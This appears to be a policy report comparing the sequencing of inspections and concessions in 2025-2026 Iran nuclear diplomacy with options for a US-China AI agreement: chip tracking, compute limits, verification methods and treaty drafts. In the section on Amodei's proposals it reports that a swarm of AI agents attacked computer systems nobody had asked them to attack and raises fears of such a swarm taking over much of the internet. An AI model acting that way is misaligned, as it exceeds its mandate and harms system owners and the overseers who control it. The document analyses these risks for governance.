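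Snapback worked as intended, since Russia and China wanted to prevent the sanctions and could not. But both then refused to recognise the sanctions, which weakened their effect. The Europeans had also used their strongest threat, so they had less to offer Iran in exchange for access.

Some inspections resumed that autumn. The IAEA (2025) told its board on 19 November that inspectors had visited many of the facilities that the attacks had not damaged. The next day, the board passed a resolution demanding information about the uranium, and Iran cancelled the September agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

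### Relief before nuclear steps in 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, during another period of negotiations, and killed Khamenei. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers, and the United States later blockaded Iran. After a ceasefire in April, Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum on 17 June.

The *Islamabad Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) almost reversed the order of 2015. The United States would immediately begin lifting its blockade and issue waivers for Iranian oil exports. Iran would let commercial ships through the strait. The two sides would negotiate a final deal only after these steps had begun, and would have 60 days to do so unless they agreed to extend the talks. The memorandum left Iran's enriched uranium and the permanent end of sanctions to that deal.

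An American official quoted in *Trump, Pezeshkian Sign Deal Aimed At Ending Iran War* said that Iran "wouldn't get any money unless they performed". This was true of the larger rewards, such as a promised $300 billion reconstruction plan, but Iran could sell oil before it took any nuclear step. Davenport (2026) reports in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks* that both American parties criticised this early relief. Washington kept some protection, since the oil licence ran only until 21 August. It also got the strait reopened, which was probably more urgent than the uranium.

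The memorandum set a minimum for the uranium of "down blending", or dilution, inside Iran under IAEA supervision. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) objected that Iran could reverse this. That is correct, but the work required would depend on how far Iran diluted the uranium. Iran would have to repeat all the enrichment if it diluted the uranium to its natural level, but only about a third of the work or less if it stopped at about 4 per cent. Either would lengthen breakout time, because uranium at 60 per cent needs only about 2 per cent of the full enrichment work to reach weapons grade.

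A greater weakness was the promise that Iran would "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" during the talks. The memorandum did not require Iran to readmit inspectors first, so nobody could establish what the status quo was. Vice President JD Vance expected early discussions about inspections, but Iran wanted relief before inspections. Its deputy foreign minister said on 24 June that there was "no plan for access" to the bombed sites and that a final agreement would settle the matter.

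The negotiators never got to test this order. Within two weeks of the announcement, the United States struck Iran again after blaming Iran for drone attacks on ships, and the ceasefire collapsed in early July. *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires* (Al Bawaba, 2026) reports that Trump said on 17 August that he did not intend to extend the memorandum. By early September, Lee, Magdy and Amiri were describing new American strikes and a campaign to cut off Iran's remaining trade in *Trump turns to a dual economic and military approach* (2026).

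### Inspected sites as targets

IAEA inspectors had visited the declared sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan many times, but there is no public evidence that the agency gave Israel or the United States targeting information. An Iranian opposition group had exposed Natanz in 2002, and American, British and French leaders had revealed Fordow in 2009, before inspectors first went to either site. Israel also found and killed military commanders and scientists whom no inspector had been tracking.

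Even so, the attacks make Iran's fear of inspection more reasonable. Iran had declared these sites and opened them to inspectors, and they were attacked anyway. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, describes an Iranian view that compliance "invites vulnerability rather than protection". An inspection now would also reveal more than one before the war, because inspectors could establish which tunnels survived and where the uranium is. Both facts would help someone planning another strike.

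Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. The IAEA planned to visit the next day, but the bombing began and inspectors never reached the plant, which is now one of the hardest to account for. In November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material. Diplomats believed it was in a tunnel network that the attackers had bombed, so keeping its location secret may not have protected it. An Iranian official could still conclude that the visit would only have made the plant easier to destroy.

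Iran made a version of this argument to IAEA members on 18 November 2026. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports Iran's claim that inspection findings could reach the United States, which sits on the agency's board, and help it plan attacks. Iran also cited an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. The reward is hard to reconcile with a promise that inspection data will stay confidential, though it does not prove that any inspector would sell secrets.

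The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied the next day that inspectors had long been ready to return and faced no technical obstacle. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). They had a strong legal case, because Iran's inspection agreement under the Non-Proliferation Treaty still applied after the JCPOA ended. They also had good reason to worry about uranium that nobody had verified for almost 18 months. But they were asking Iran to reveal what remained of its programme while one of them was still threatening to bomb it.

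Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that IAEA head Rafael Grossi proposed "incremental steps". Inspectors might, for example, begin at damaged sites that no longer hold uranium and leave the surviving tunnels until later. Iran would reveal less at each stage, but this would delay the visit that matters most to Western governments and would not prevent an attack between stages. Iran would probably want the strikes to stop first, while Washington would want to know where the uranium was before giving up the option of bombing it.

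*Trump Declares He's Done Chasing a Deal With Iran* (Charles, 2026) reported on 4 December 2026 that Trump had stopped seeking an agreement and would keep the blockade in place. In the latest quarter on which Grossi had reported, inspectors had visited only one Iranian nuclear site, the Bushehr power station, which the attacks had not damaged.

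## What the United States and China ask of each other on AI

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but not on limits or inspections. They have not yet debated whether inspection or limits should come first in an AI agreement, though their positions on smaller questions suggest which order each would prefer.

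### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the first took place in September as part of trade negotiations in the United States. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that, at the talks, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty.

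The two governments announced the result at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House text sets up a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese text is almost the same but calls the technology AI. However, CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's claim that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

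The White House did not define what counts as an incident, so each government can decide what to report. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements also did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

The next round of the dialogue was due in November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). It is unclear whether that round took place. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the round as due that month.

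Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but accounts of what they agreed on AI differ. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about safety risks and keep AI under human control. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes an agreement that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails", which the Chinese account does not mention.

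A promise to keep humans involved has a precedent. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon, according to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026). Such promises are easy to make because neither side has to give up a capability. They are also very hard to verify, since an inspector who saw an officer approve an attack could not tell whether the officer had thought about it or just accepted a computer's recommendation.

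### What the American government wants

Washington wants more information about Chinese AI but does not want to negotiate over its own advantage. Bessent said in September that more transparency between "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" was very important. U.S. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen these controls more consistently than any other issue.

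Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argued after the Shenzhen meeting that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead. Three days before that meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

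The administration also opposes giving an international body power over AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and rejected "a globalist scheme of control" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). This position would not rule out a treaty between the two countries, but it makes an inspectorate like the IAEA or the OPCW unlikely. The two countries would probably have to inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty.

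The American position has changed a good deal since the Baruch Plan, perhaps because the United States can no longer count on a friendly majority in the United Nations.

### Amodei's three steps

Some Americans want their government to seek more than warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argued for slowing the development of the most advanced models (Amodei, 2026). He was worried partly because AI was speeding up AI research and partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over much of the internet.

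He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they could check safety practices and the training of new models.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments where the law made this difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

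Amodei wrote that the steps don't have to come strictly in this order. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its competitors, and by November it had begun working with such evaluators.

The first step is a kind of inspection first, but the inspectors would check American companies on behalf of Americans. China would have little reason to accept their findings unless it could verify them itself. The step could still help a later agreement, because the companies would learn how much they can show outsiders without revealing trade secrets. Britain learned something similar from its practice inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

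The second step may make the third harder. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, which criticizes Amodei's plan, argues that a system built around a closed group of states will struggle with verification and legitimacy. Amodei could reply that American companies need not wait for China before making their own models safer. That is a good argument for modest safety measures but a weaker one for a large slowdown, which might let Chinese companies catch up.

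Amodei would respond to that danger by continuing to restrict chips. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the third step as coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Amodei also said that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Anthropic has argued separately that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should not squander it. Beijing could see this as a request to slow down and stay behind.

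### Goldstein and Salib's threat

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China would refuse such a request because it will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to threaten "throttling", presumably cutting off more of the chips and computing power China needs, to get a deal in which both countries slow down.

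Goldstein and Salib had already argued for cooperation in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched recent American ones. In their newer proposal, they add a penalty for refusing and treat throttling as something to bargain with, whereas Amodei wants to keep export controls during any coordination with China.

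The threat would work only if China believed that the United States would stop holding it back after a deal. The American withdrawal from the Iran deal in 2018 gives China some reason to doubt that.

For the American threat to work, China would also have to need American technology. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best American AI chips they can buy with a licence, because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were "probably many years behind". Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese state media and commentators that more restrictions would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. These commentators and media have an obvious interest in saying so, but the weak orders fit their account. If they are right, the threat will weaken over time, and carrying it out would weaken it faster.

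### What Beijing wants

China also wants the United States to treat it as an equal. In May its foreign ministry called the two countries "two leading AI powers", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent called them No. 1 and No. 2, which implies a ranking that China has not accepted.

The same difference appears in how the two governments describe their overall relationship. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, found that they meant different things by "strategic stability" after the May summit. The White House based it on "fairness and reciprocity" and presented a list of practical gains, while Beijing presented a doctrine. Chinese officials usually put "respect" before fairness and reciprocity.

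On 16 November a journalist asked China's foreign ministry about an AI supply chain agreement that the United States had signed with nine other countries. Spokesperson Mao Ning replied that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed and exclusive groups (曾, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026). In September another spokesperson had said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, alongside its dialogue with Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). China's preference for the United Nations conflicts directly with Kratsios's position, but it does not commit China to admitting UN inspectors.

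Some Chinese experts are optimistic. A commentary from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising and welcomed a more pragmatic approach to AI. Others seem more suspicious. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls reminding someone in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is a single anonymous remark, but it suggests that China may not see the Cold War treaties as an attractive model.

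None of these Chinese statements mentions inspection. China's record in the chemical weapons talks is some guide to its likely position. It tried to restrict challenge inspections but joined the treaty anyway when that failed.

### Where the old dilemma returns

A freeze on advanced AI chips would favour the United States, as Lyndon Johnson's proposed missile freeze would have in 1964. If the United States had 10 million chips and China had 2 million when the freeze began, the United States would keep five times as many. A pause in training new models that did not limit chips could leave China further behind. If the United States added 5 million chips during the pause and China added 1 million, the gap would grow from 8 million to 12 million.

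An equal limit on how powerful models may become would have the opposite effect. American companies would have to wait at the limit while Chinese companies caught up. Washington would be giving up its lead, so it would want very good evidence that Chinese companies were not secretly exceeding the limit.

Inspectors looking for that evidence could learn what chips China has, including any it obtained despite export controls, and how well its domestically made chips work. Bessent can now only estimate how far behind those chips are. With better information, American officials could work out which restrictions would do the most damage. Chinese officials might fear this use of inspection as much as Khrushchev feared that inspectors would find targets for bombers. Inspectors might also learn how Chinese companies train their models or discover military work in the same data centres.

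Former American officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. They were arguing for the talks, but a Chinese official could cite the same point as a reason to say very little in them.

China wants the United States to loosen the export controls that protect the American lead, which is the closest request to disarmament first. The United States has asked for transparency and refused to discuss the controls. But China has not made their removal a condition for talks, and it accepted the incident channel without getting any relief from them. The two governments could agree on the channel because an alert reveals little and requires neither side to give up anything.

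### American secrets and the fear of an accident

The United States also has a lot to lose from inspection. Amodei would let trusted evaluators see how companies train their models, but a Chinese inspector with the same access could take home methods that took an American company years to develop. American officials would probably object, as they did to Soviet inspectors in 1987. If both countries are worried about exposure, they may settle for narrow inspections that protect them both, or decide against inspections altogether.

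A larger difference from the Cold War is that an AI system might harm the country that builds it. The Soviet Union did not have to worry that a hidden missile would start acting on its own. Xi wants AI to remain under human control, and Bessent has named "runaway AI" as one of the two main risks the leaders should discuss. If both governments believe in this danger, each has a reason to avoid a reckless secret project even if nobody would detect it.

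Coe and Vaynman's model gives a rough idea of how much this could help. In the earlier example, a deal was possible if the monitoring state could detect about 12 per cent of secret investments in each period. If a successful secret project also had a one-in-five chance of causing an accident that left the cheater with nothing, the cheater's expected result from a conflict would fall from 5.5 to 4.4. With everything else equal, the required detection rate would drop to about 3 per cent.

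The fear of an accident helps much less if each government trusts its own engineers and worries only about the other's, because each would then want its rival to slow down while it carried on. Bessent's remarks fit this pattern fairly well, since he warns about dangerous Chinese models and wants American companies to stay ahead.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on the risks of rapid AI progress and to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement. The two countries could do this without China opening its data centres or the United States loosening its export controls.

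## How an AI agreement could order its obligations

An AI agreement could cover chips, the data centres that house them, the training runs that produce new models, the research that makes training more efficient, and the finished models. Inspectors could check some of these much more easily than others, which limits how negotiators can order the obligations.

### What governments could declare and limit

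Chips are the closest thing in AI to a countable weapon. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and one company makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors could therefore track most new chips from a few factories to their data centres.

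Existing chips are harder to account for. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the sites of only 15 per cent. It used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could presumably find many more. If inspectors followed every new chip, a state could hide only chips it already had, so an accurate first count would make hiding chips much harder.

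Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts of power, but they might miss smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough to run roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100s, a 2022 chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power.

A limit on training runs would probably be set in training compute, the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ useful FLOP per second, so 1,000 H100s need about 12 days to do 10²⁴ FLOP. Training compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. To verify such a limit, inspectors have to know both where the chips are and what they are doing.

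Research is even harder to check because it depends mainly on people and ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to verify limits on research. Some are meant to find secret projects, and others to monitor declared organisations or the use of declared chips.

A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has it can copy. Inspectors who watch a crew cut up a missile know there is one fewer missile, but if they watch a company delete a model, they know only that it has deleted one copy. Inspectors in South Africa could account for the uranium, but they would have no similar way to account for copies of a file. The United States therefore could not prove that it had given up a model. If China demanded disarmament first, it would have to ask for cuts in chips or limits on future training.

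Another reason to limit training early is that once a dangerous model exists, an agreement has to control everyone who might run it. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest keeping a model's weights inside a secure data centre and monitoring the site closely. That could work for a new model, but it would be too late for one whose weights a company has already published.

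### Which methods are ready

Governments could start monitoring from outside immediately, because they already have satellites, spies, sales records and data on electricity use. These can show where large data centres are, but not much about what happens inside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate for the method.

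According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could also immediately begin visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to check that no chips leave. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, write that interviews and whistleblower programmes need relatively little preparation, although their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

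Establishing what the chips are computing is much harder. Inspectors could ask a company to declare its work and then rerun samples to see whether the results match. But the company would want the reruns done on a computer that could not leak its methods, and the inspectors would want one that the company could not manipulate, so the two governments would first have to build a data centre that both trusted. Software can already recognise AI training with about 95 per cent accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic, but only where the operator cooperates.

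Technical proofs could eventually replace some of this access. The simplest would check a chip's location from how long the chip takes to answer a message. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that answers a trusted server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as new but not invasive, and on-site inspection as established but invasive.

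More ambitious proofs would show that a chip had stayed within a limit without revealing what it was computing. A meter built into the chip could count its operations, or a device attached to the network cables could compare the traffic with the work the company had declared. Neither is ready for use in verifying an agreement between rival states. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop meters and similar features, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. Scher and Thiergart were more optimistic about one device that could be added to existing chips. They thought engineers could design and test it in less than two years.

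The least intrusive methods are therefore the least developed. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. That is probably true for inspectors, but it does little to reassure a government that fears what they will see. If the two countries want an agreement soon, they will have to accept more intrusion than they would have to in a few years.

Even perfect proofs from every declared data centre would not show whether a country had an undeclared one. American negotiators raised the same objection to the Soviet plan in 1961. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips, but explicitly excludes undeclared chips from its scope. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

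*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper with Chinese and Western co-authors, recommends that the two countries develop verification methods in ways both can trust. Neither government would have to accept a limit before this work began.

### Better monitoring and better spying

Daley warns that progress in verification could make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a modest deal in which the United States and China declare every training run above a certain size and let a joint secretariat check records of chip use. They could still carry out these runs, so the deal would only reduce the risk of surprise.

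Even these records could be valuable intelligence. A series of reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of failed chips might show how reliable a country's computing is. An AI system could combine the records with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers. The other government could also keep the data and analyse it later with a better system, so the host would have to guess what future AI might infer.

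Daley expects this to become a loop. A government that fears spying shares less data. Its rival becomes less sure that the government is complying, so it demands more access. Better analysis may reduce the uncertainty, but it also gives the government more reason to withhold data.

His remedy is "filterability", which means separating evidence of compliance from everything else and letting the host check what inspectors collect, keep and pass on. For example, a device might report only that no training run at a site had exceeded the limit that month. Inspectors under the INF Treaty had a sensor that could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one. But no comparable measurement can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. A filter for AI would probably have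 to report something simpler, such as the amount of computing used.

Daley admits that nobody knows whether filterability would work against a hostile state. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks in six narrow verification tasks, which fall far short of a whole inspection system. A filter also cannot control what intelligence agencies learn elsewhere, and it would help less when inspectors must walk through a suspected military site. It seems most useful for routine checks at declared data centres, where it could reduce the need for people to look at the code.

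He recommends that the two countries test possible systems together before their negotiating positions harden. Seismologists did this for the nuclear test ban, but their work took two decades. AI researchers would need much shorter rounds of testing.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft

The most detailed proposal for a binding agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that fears AI could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI much smarter than humans until it is safe, which they think could take decades. They acknowledge that governments are not ready to sign such an agreement and sketch one way to reach it:

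1. The United States and China make a joint declaration on responsible AI, begin tracking chips, make limited declarations and start research on verification.
2. Each year they confidentially tell each other what their most important AI systems can do and where their data centres are. They also give notice of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
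4. The limits become binding.

Two later stages cover solving the safety problems and eventually building the technology. Scher and colleagues call the path a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. The sequence is close to inspection first. China would reveal the location and capacity of its data centres in the second stage and help test verification in the third, while American companies remained free to train larger models. If the United States then refused limits, it would have kept its lead and learned a good deal about China's computing.

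The final agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller ones would need no permission. These limits are strict enough that they would have banned the training run for V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the maximum. Every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The table shows why, using the draft's estimates of how long different numbers of chips would take to reach the two limits.

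| H100s or equivalent | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 2 minutes | 3 hours |

A large data centre could exceed the upper limit in an afternoon, long before a visiting inspector could arrive. A dangerous model might need far more computing than the limit allows, but even a run 100 times that size would take 100,000 H100s only about 12 days. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the chips, at first with inspectors who have ongoing physical access. The operator would have to switch off any chips whose activity the inspectors could not verify.

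The training limits would apply as soon as the agreement took effect, before inspectors had found all the chips. Under the draft, monitoring is expected to begin on the first day at sites with more than 10,000 H100s, by day 10 at those with more than 1,000, and by day 100 at those with more than 100. This order is sensible because the largest sites hold most of the chips and could break the limits fastest. The main text gives states only 120 days to register every group above 16 H100s, but according to an appendix, finding the smallest ones is expected to take up to two years. For most of that time, each country would follow the limits without a complete count of the other's chips.

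Taiwan is another difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China claims it as its territory. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities even though Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### When the suspect has a veto

Under the MIRI draft, any member could request a challenge inspection. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours of approval, and no country would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year. The weak point is approval, which would require consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China.

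Under the draft's rule, if Washington suspected a secret data centre in China, an inspection would need Beijing's vote, and the United States could likewise block any inspection of its own sites. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. The draft's rule might work well against a smaller country that both powers distrusted, but it gives them almost no protection from each other.

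Since a refusal would be only weak evidence of cheating, the other government would need more information. The draft relies on American and Chinese intelligence agencies to keep checking independently and gives them all the data its technical body collects. As a last resort, it would also allow members to sabotage or bomb a project they had credible evidence against. Settling a disagreement over access that way would be very dangerous because both countries have nuclear weapons.

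The two countries would have one milder way to respond. Inspectors from both must approve medium-sized training runs, so the United States could withhold approval for Chinese runs until China opened the suspected site, and China could do the same to American companies. This would put pressure on a government that wanted to continue permitted AI work, but less on one that had decided to rely on a secret project.

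A better rule might give each power the right to inspect the other a few times a year without a vote, like the quota Khrushchev proposed for the test ban. The two sides would have to agree on the number of inspections and on managed access for military sites. But before accepting limits on its own AI, each would know that the other could not block every inspection.

### What delay costs

A limit on training compute weakens as researchers learn to produce equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a fixed limit becomes about five times as permissive in 18 months (3¹·⁵ ≈ 5.2). If algorithms instead became six times as efficient each year, the limit would become about 15 times as permissive in the same period (6¹·⁵ ≈ 14.7). A run at 10²⁴ FLOP could then produce a model that would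 have needed about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP 18 months earlier.

Ansari's shortest estimate for developing meters inside chips is also eighteen months. If the two countries then waited four more years for those chips to spread, even threefold annual progress would make the original limit more than 400 times as permissive.

They could lower the limit to compensate, but would then have to watch smaller sites. After 18 months of sixfold annual progress, a training run that once needed 10,000 H100s would need only about 680 for the same length of time. A site that small is well below the size satellites can reliably detect. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as limits fall, verification would fail first at finding hidden chips. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into more efficient training, even though they call such restrictions "normally a bad idea".

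Waiting can also increase the lead that an agreement is supposed to limit. In the earlier example of 10 million American chips and 2 million Chinese ones, suppose that the American stock doubles every year while the Chinese stock grows by half. If inspectors take 18 months to set up their system and no limits apply in the meantime, the American advantage grows from five to one to almost eight to one. China could reasonably suspect that the United States was using the preparations to get further ahead, even if the engineers needed the time.

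The lead could shrink instead if Chinese companies improved faster, and a smaller lead might make a deal easier. Daley thinks mutual warning is most plausible when neither side can be sure an advantage will last. A leading power that expects its lead to become permanent has much less reason to let its rival see what it is doing.

To reduce the delay, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, a 2023 study of lessons for AI, recommends building an incomplete verification system early, with enough legal authority to close the gaps quickly if governments later want a stronger agreement. Tracking new chips would be a good place to start, because every month without it adds to the number of chips inspectors will later have to find. But such a system would not stop the leading power from pulling ahead unless it came with at least a temporary cap.

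### A sequence in matched steps

The United States and China could instead exchange modest access for modest limits and increase both over time. The following sequence is only an illustration:

| Exchange | If China quits, the United States keeps | If the United States quits, China keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Both declare their largest data centres and accept a three-month cap on training | All its chips and models, but perhaps a smaller lead | All its chips and models, but not the secrecy of the declared sites |
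| Inspectors count chips at those sites, and both accept a shared limit on training for a year | Its larger stock of chips and its count of China's | Its chips and any progress in catching up, but the United States knows its numbers |
| Inspectors check what chips are doing and visit some undeclared sites, while the United States eases export controls and both limit their total chips | Most of its chips, but not those it has sold to China | The chips it has received, but perhaps not the secrecy of its methods or military work |

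The first exchange would cover sites with more than 10,000 H100s or the equivalent, since satellites can probably find most of them anyway. For three months, neither country would train a model using more compute than the largest existing model had used. Inspectors could not yet verify this cap properly, so it would need to be short, and each government would have to rely on its intelligence agencies and on employees willing to report violations. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. If China caught up by a month for every month of the cap and then quit, the lead would fall to about four months.

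A year-long shared limit could eliminate a seven-month lead, so Washington might refuse the second exchange as it stands. The two countries could instead renew the limit every three months, as long as the chip counts continued, so that Washington risked only three months at a time. China's greater worry would be that the count revealed which American export controls were working. Inspectors could report only the total computing power at each site, not the types of chip, but Chinese officials would still have to believe that nothing else reached Washington.

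The third exchange is much more dangerous because it could expose the commercial and military secrets that both countries most want to protect. The countries should probably wait until they have tested technical proofs that can replace some of the access. The visits to undeclared sites would be especially difficult, and the sequence postpones them without making them easier.

Easing export controls could work fairly well as a reward because the United States could release chips in batches as inspections proceeded. It could not take back a batch, but AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so China would need more. Chip-making machines, however, would let China produce its own chips long after a deal had collapsed. Scher and colleagues apply stricter rules to the machines for a similar reason. Washington would probably offer the machines last, if at all, while Beijing would value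 them more than chips because they would reduce its dependence on the United States.

Short steps would limit each country's losses from the training caps, because either could resume larger runs as soon as the other quit the agreement, but the steps would do much less to protect each country's secrets.

### When the limits would end

Both countries would also want to know how long their concessions would last. An indefinite cap could prevent the United States from ever using its advantage. If the cap ended too soon, China might fall behind again after opening its data centres to inspectors.

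Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration. They suggest lifting the restrictions only after researchers have shown for years that they can make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, and after governments have strong controls on misuse. These conditions address the dangers, but it would be hard to measure whether they had been met. Because the United States and China would both have to approve major changes, either could keep the limits in place after the other thought they were no longer needed.

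A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips. This would stop it from using the agreement to build up its computing power and then withdrawing. But it is hard to imagine either superpower complying, and the other could not force it to without risking war. The draft mentions switches inside the chips that would let either government shut down the other's data centres. The switches would make breakout much harder, but each country would have to trust its rival not to use them in an unrelated crisis.

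Finke reviewed eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one, and found that none specified achievements that would end it. He recommends a five-year agreement for AI, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and serious harm to society. If the members could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

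A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could use the last months to prepare for a new race. Knowing the end date could also discourage them from cooperating earlier, as in Deng and Conitzer's disarmament games. The possible extension makes the end somewhat uncertain, but only if the companies believe their governments might agree to it.

Finke would let a country withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a major AI data centre so far, which took about four months, so that members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. A superpower might also respect a notice period this short, whereas it would have a strong incentive to ignore a rule requiring it to surrender its chips.

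Finke expects governments to relax an agreement by gradually raising its compute limit. But if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, even a fixed limit would be 243 times as permissive after five years. The members might have to spend most of that time lowering it.
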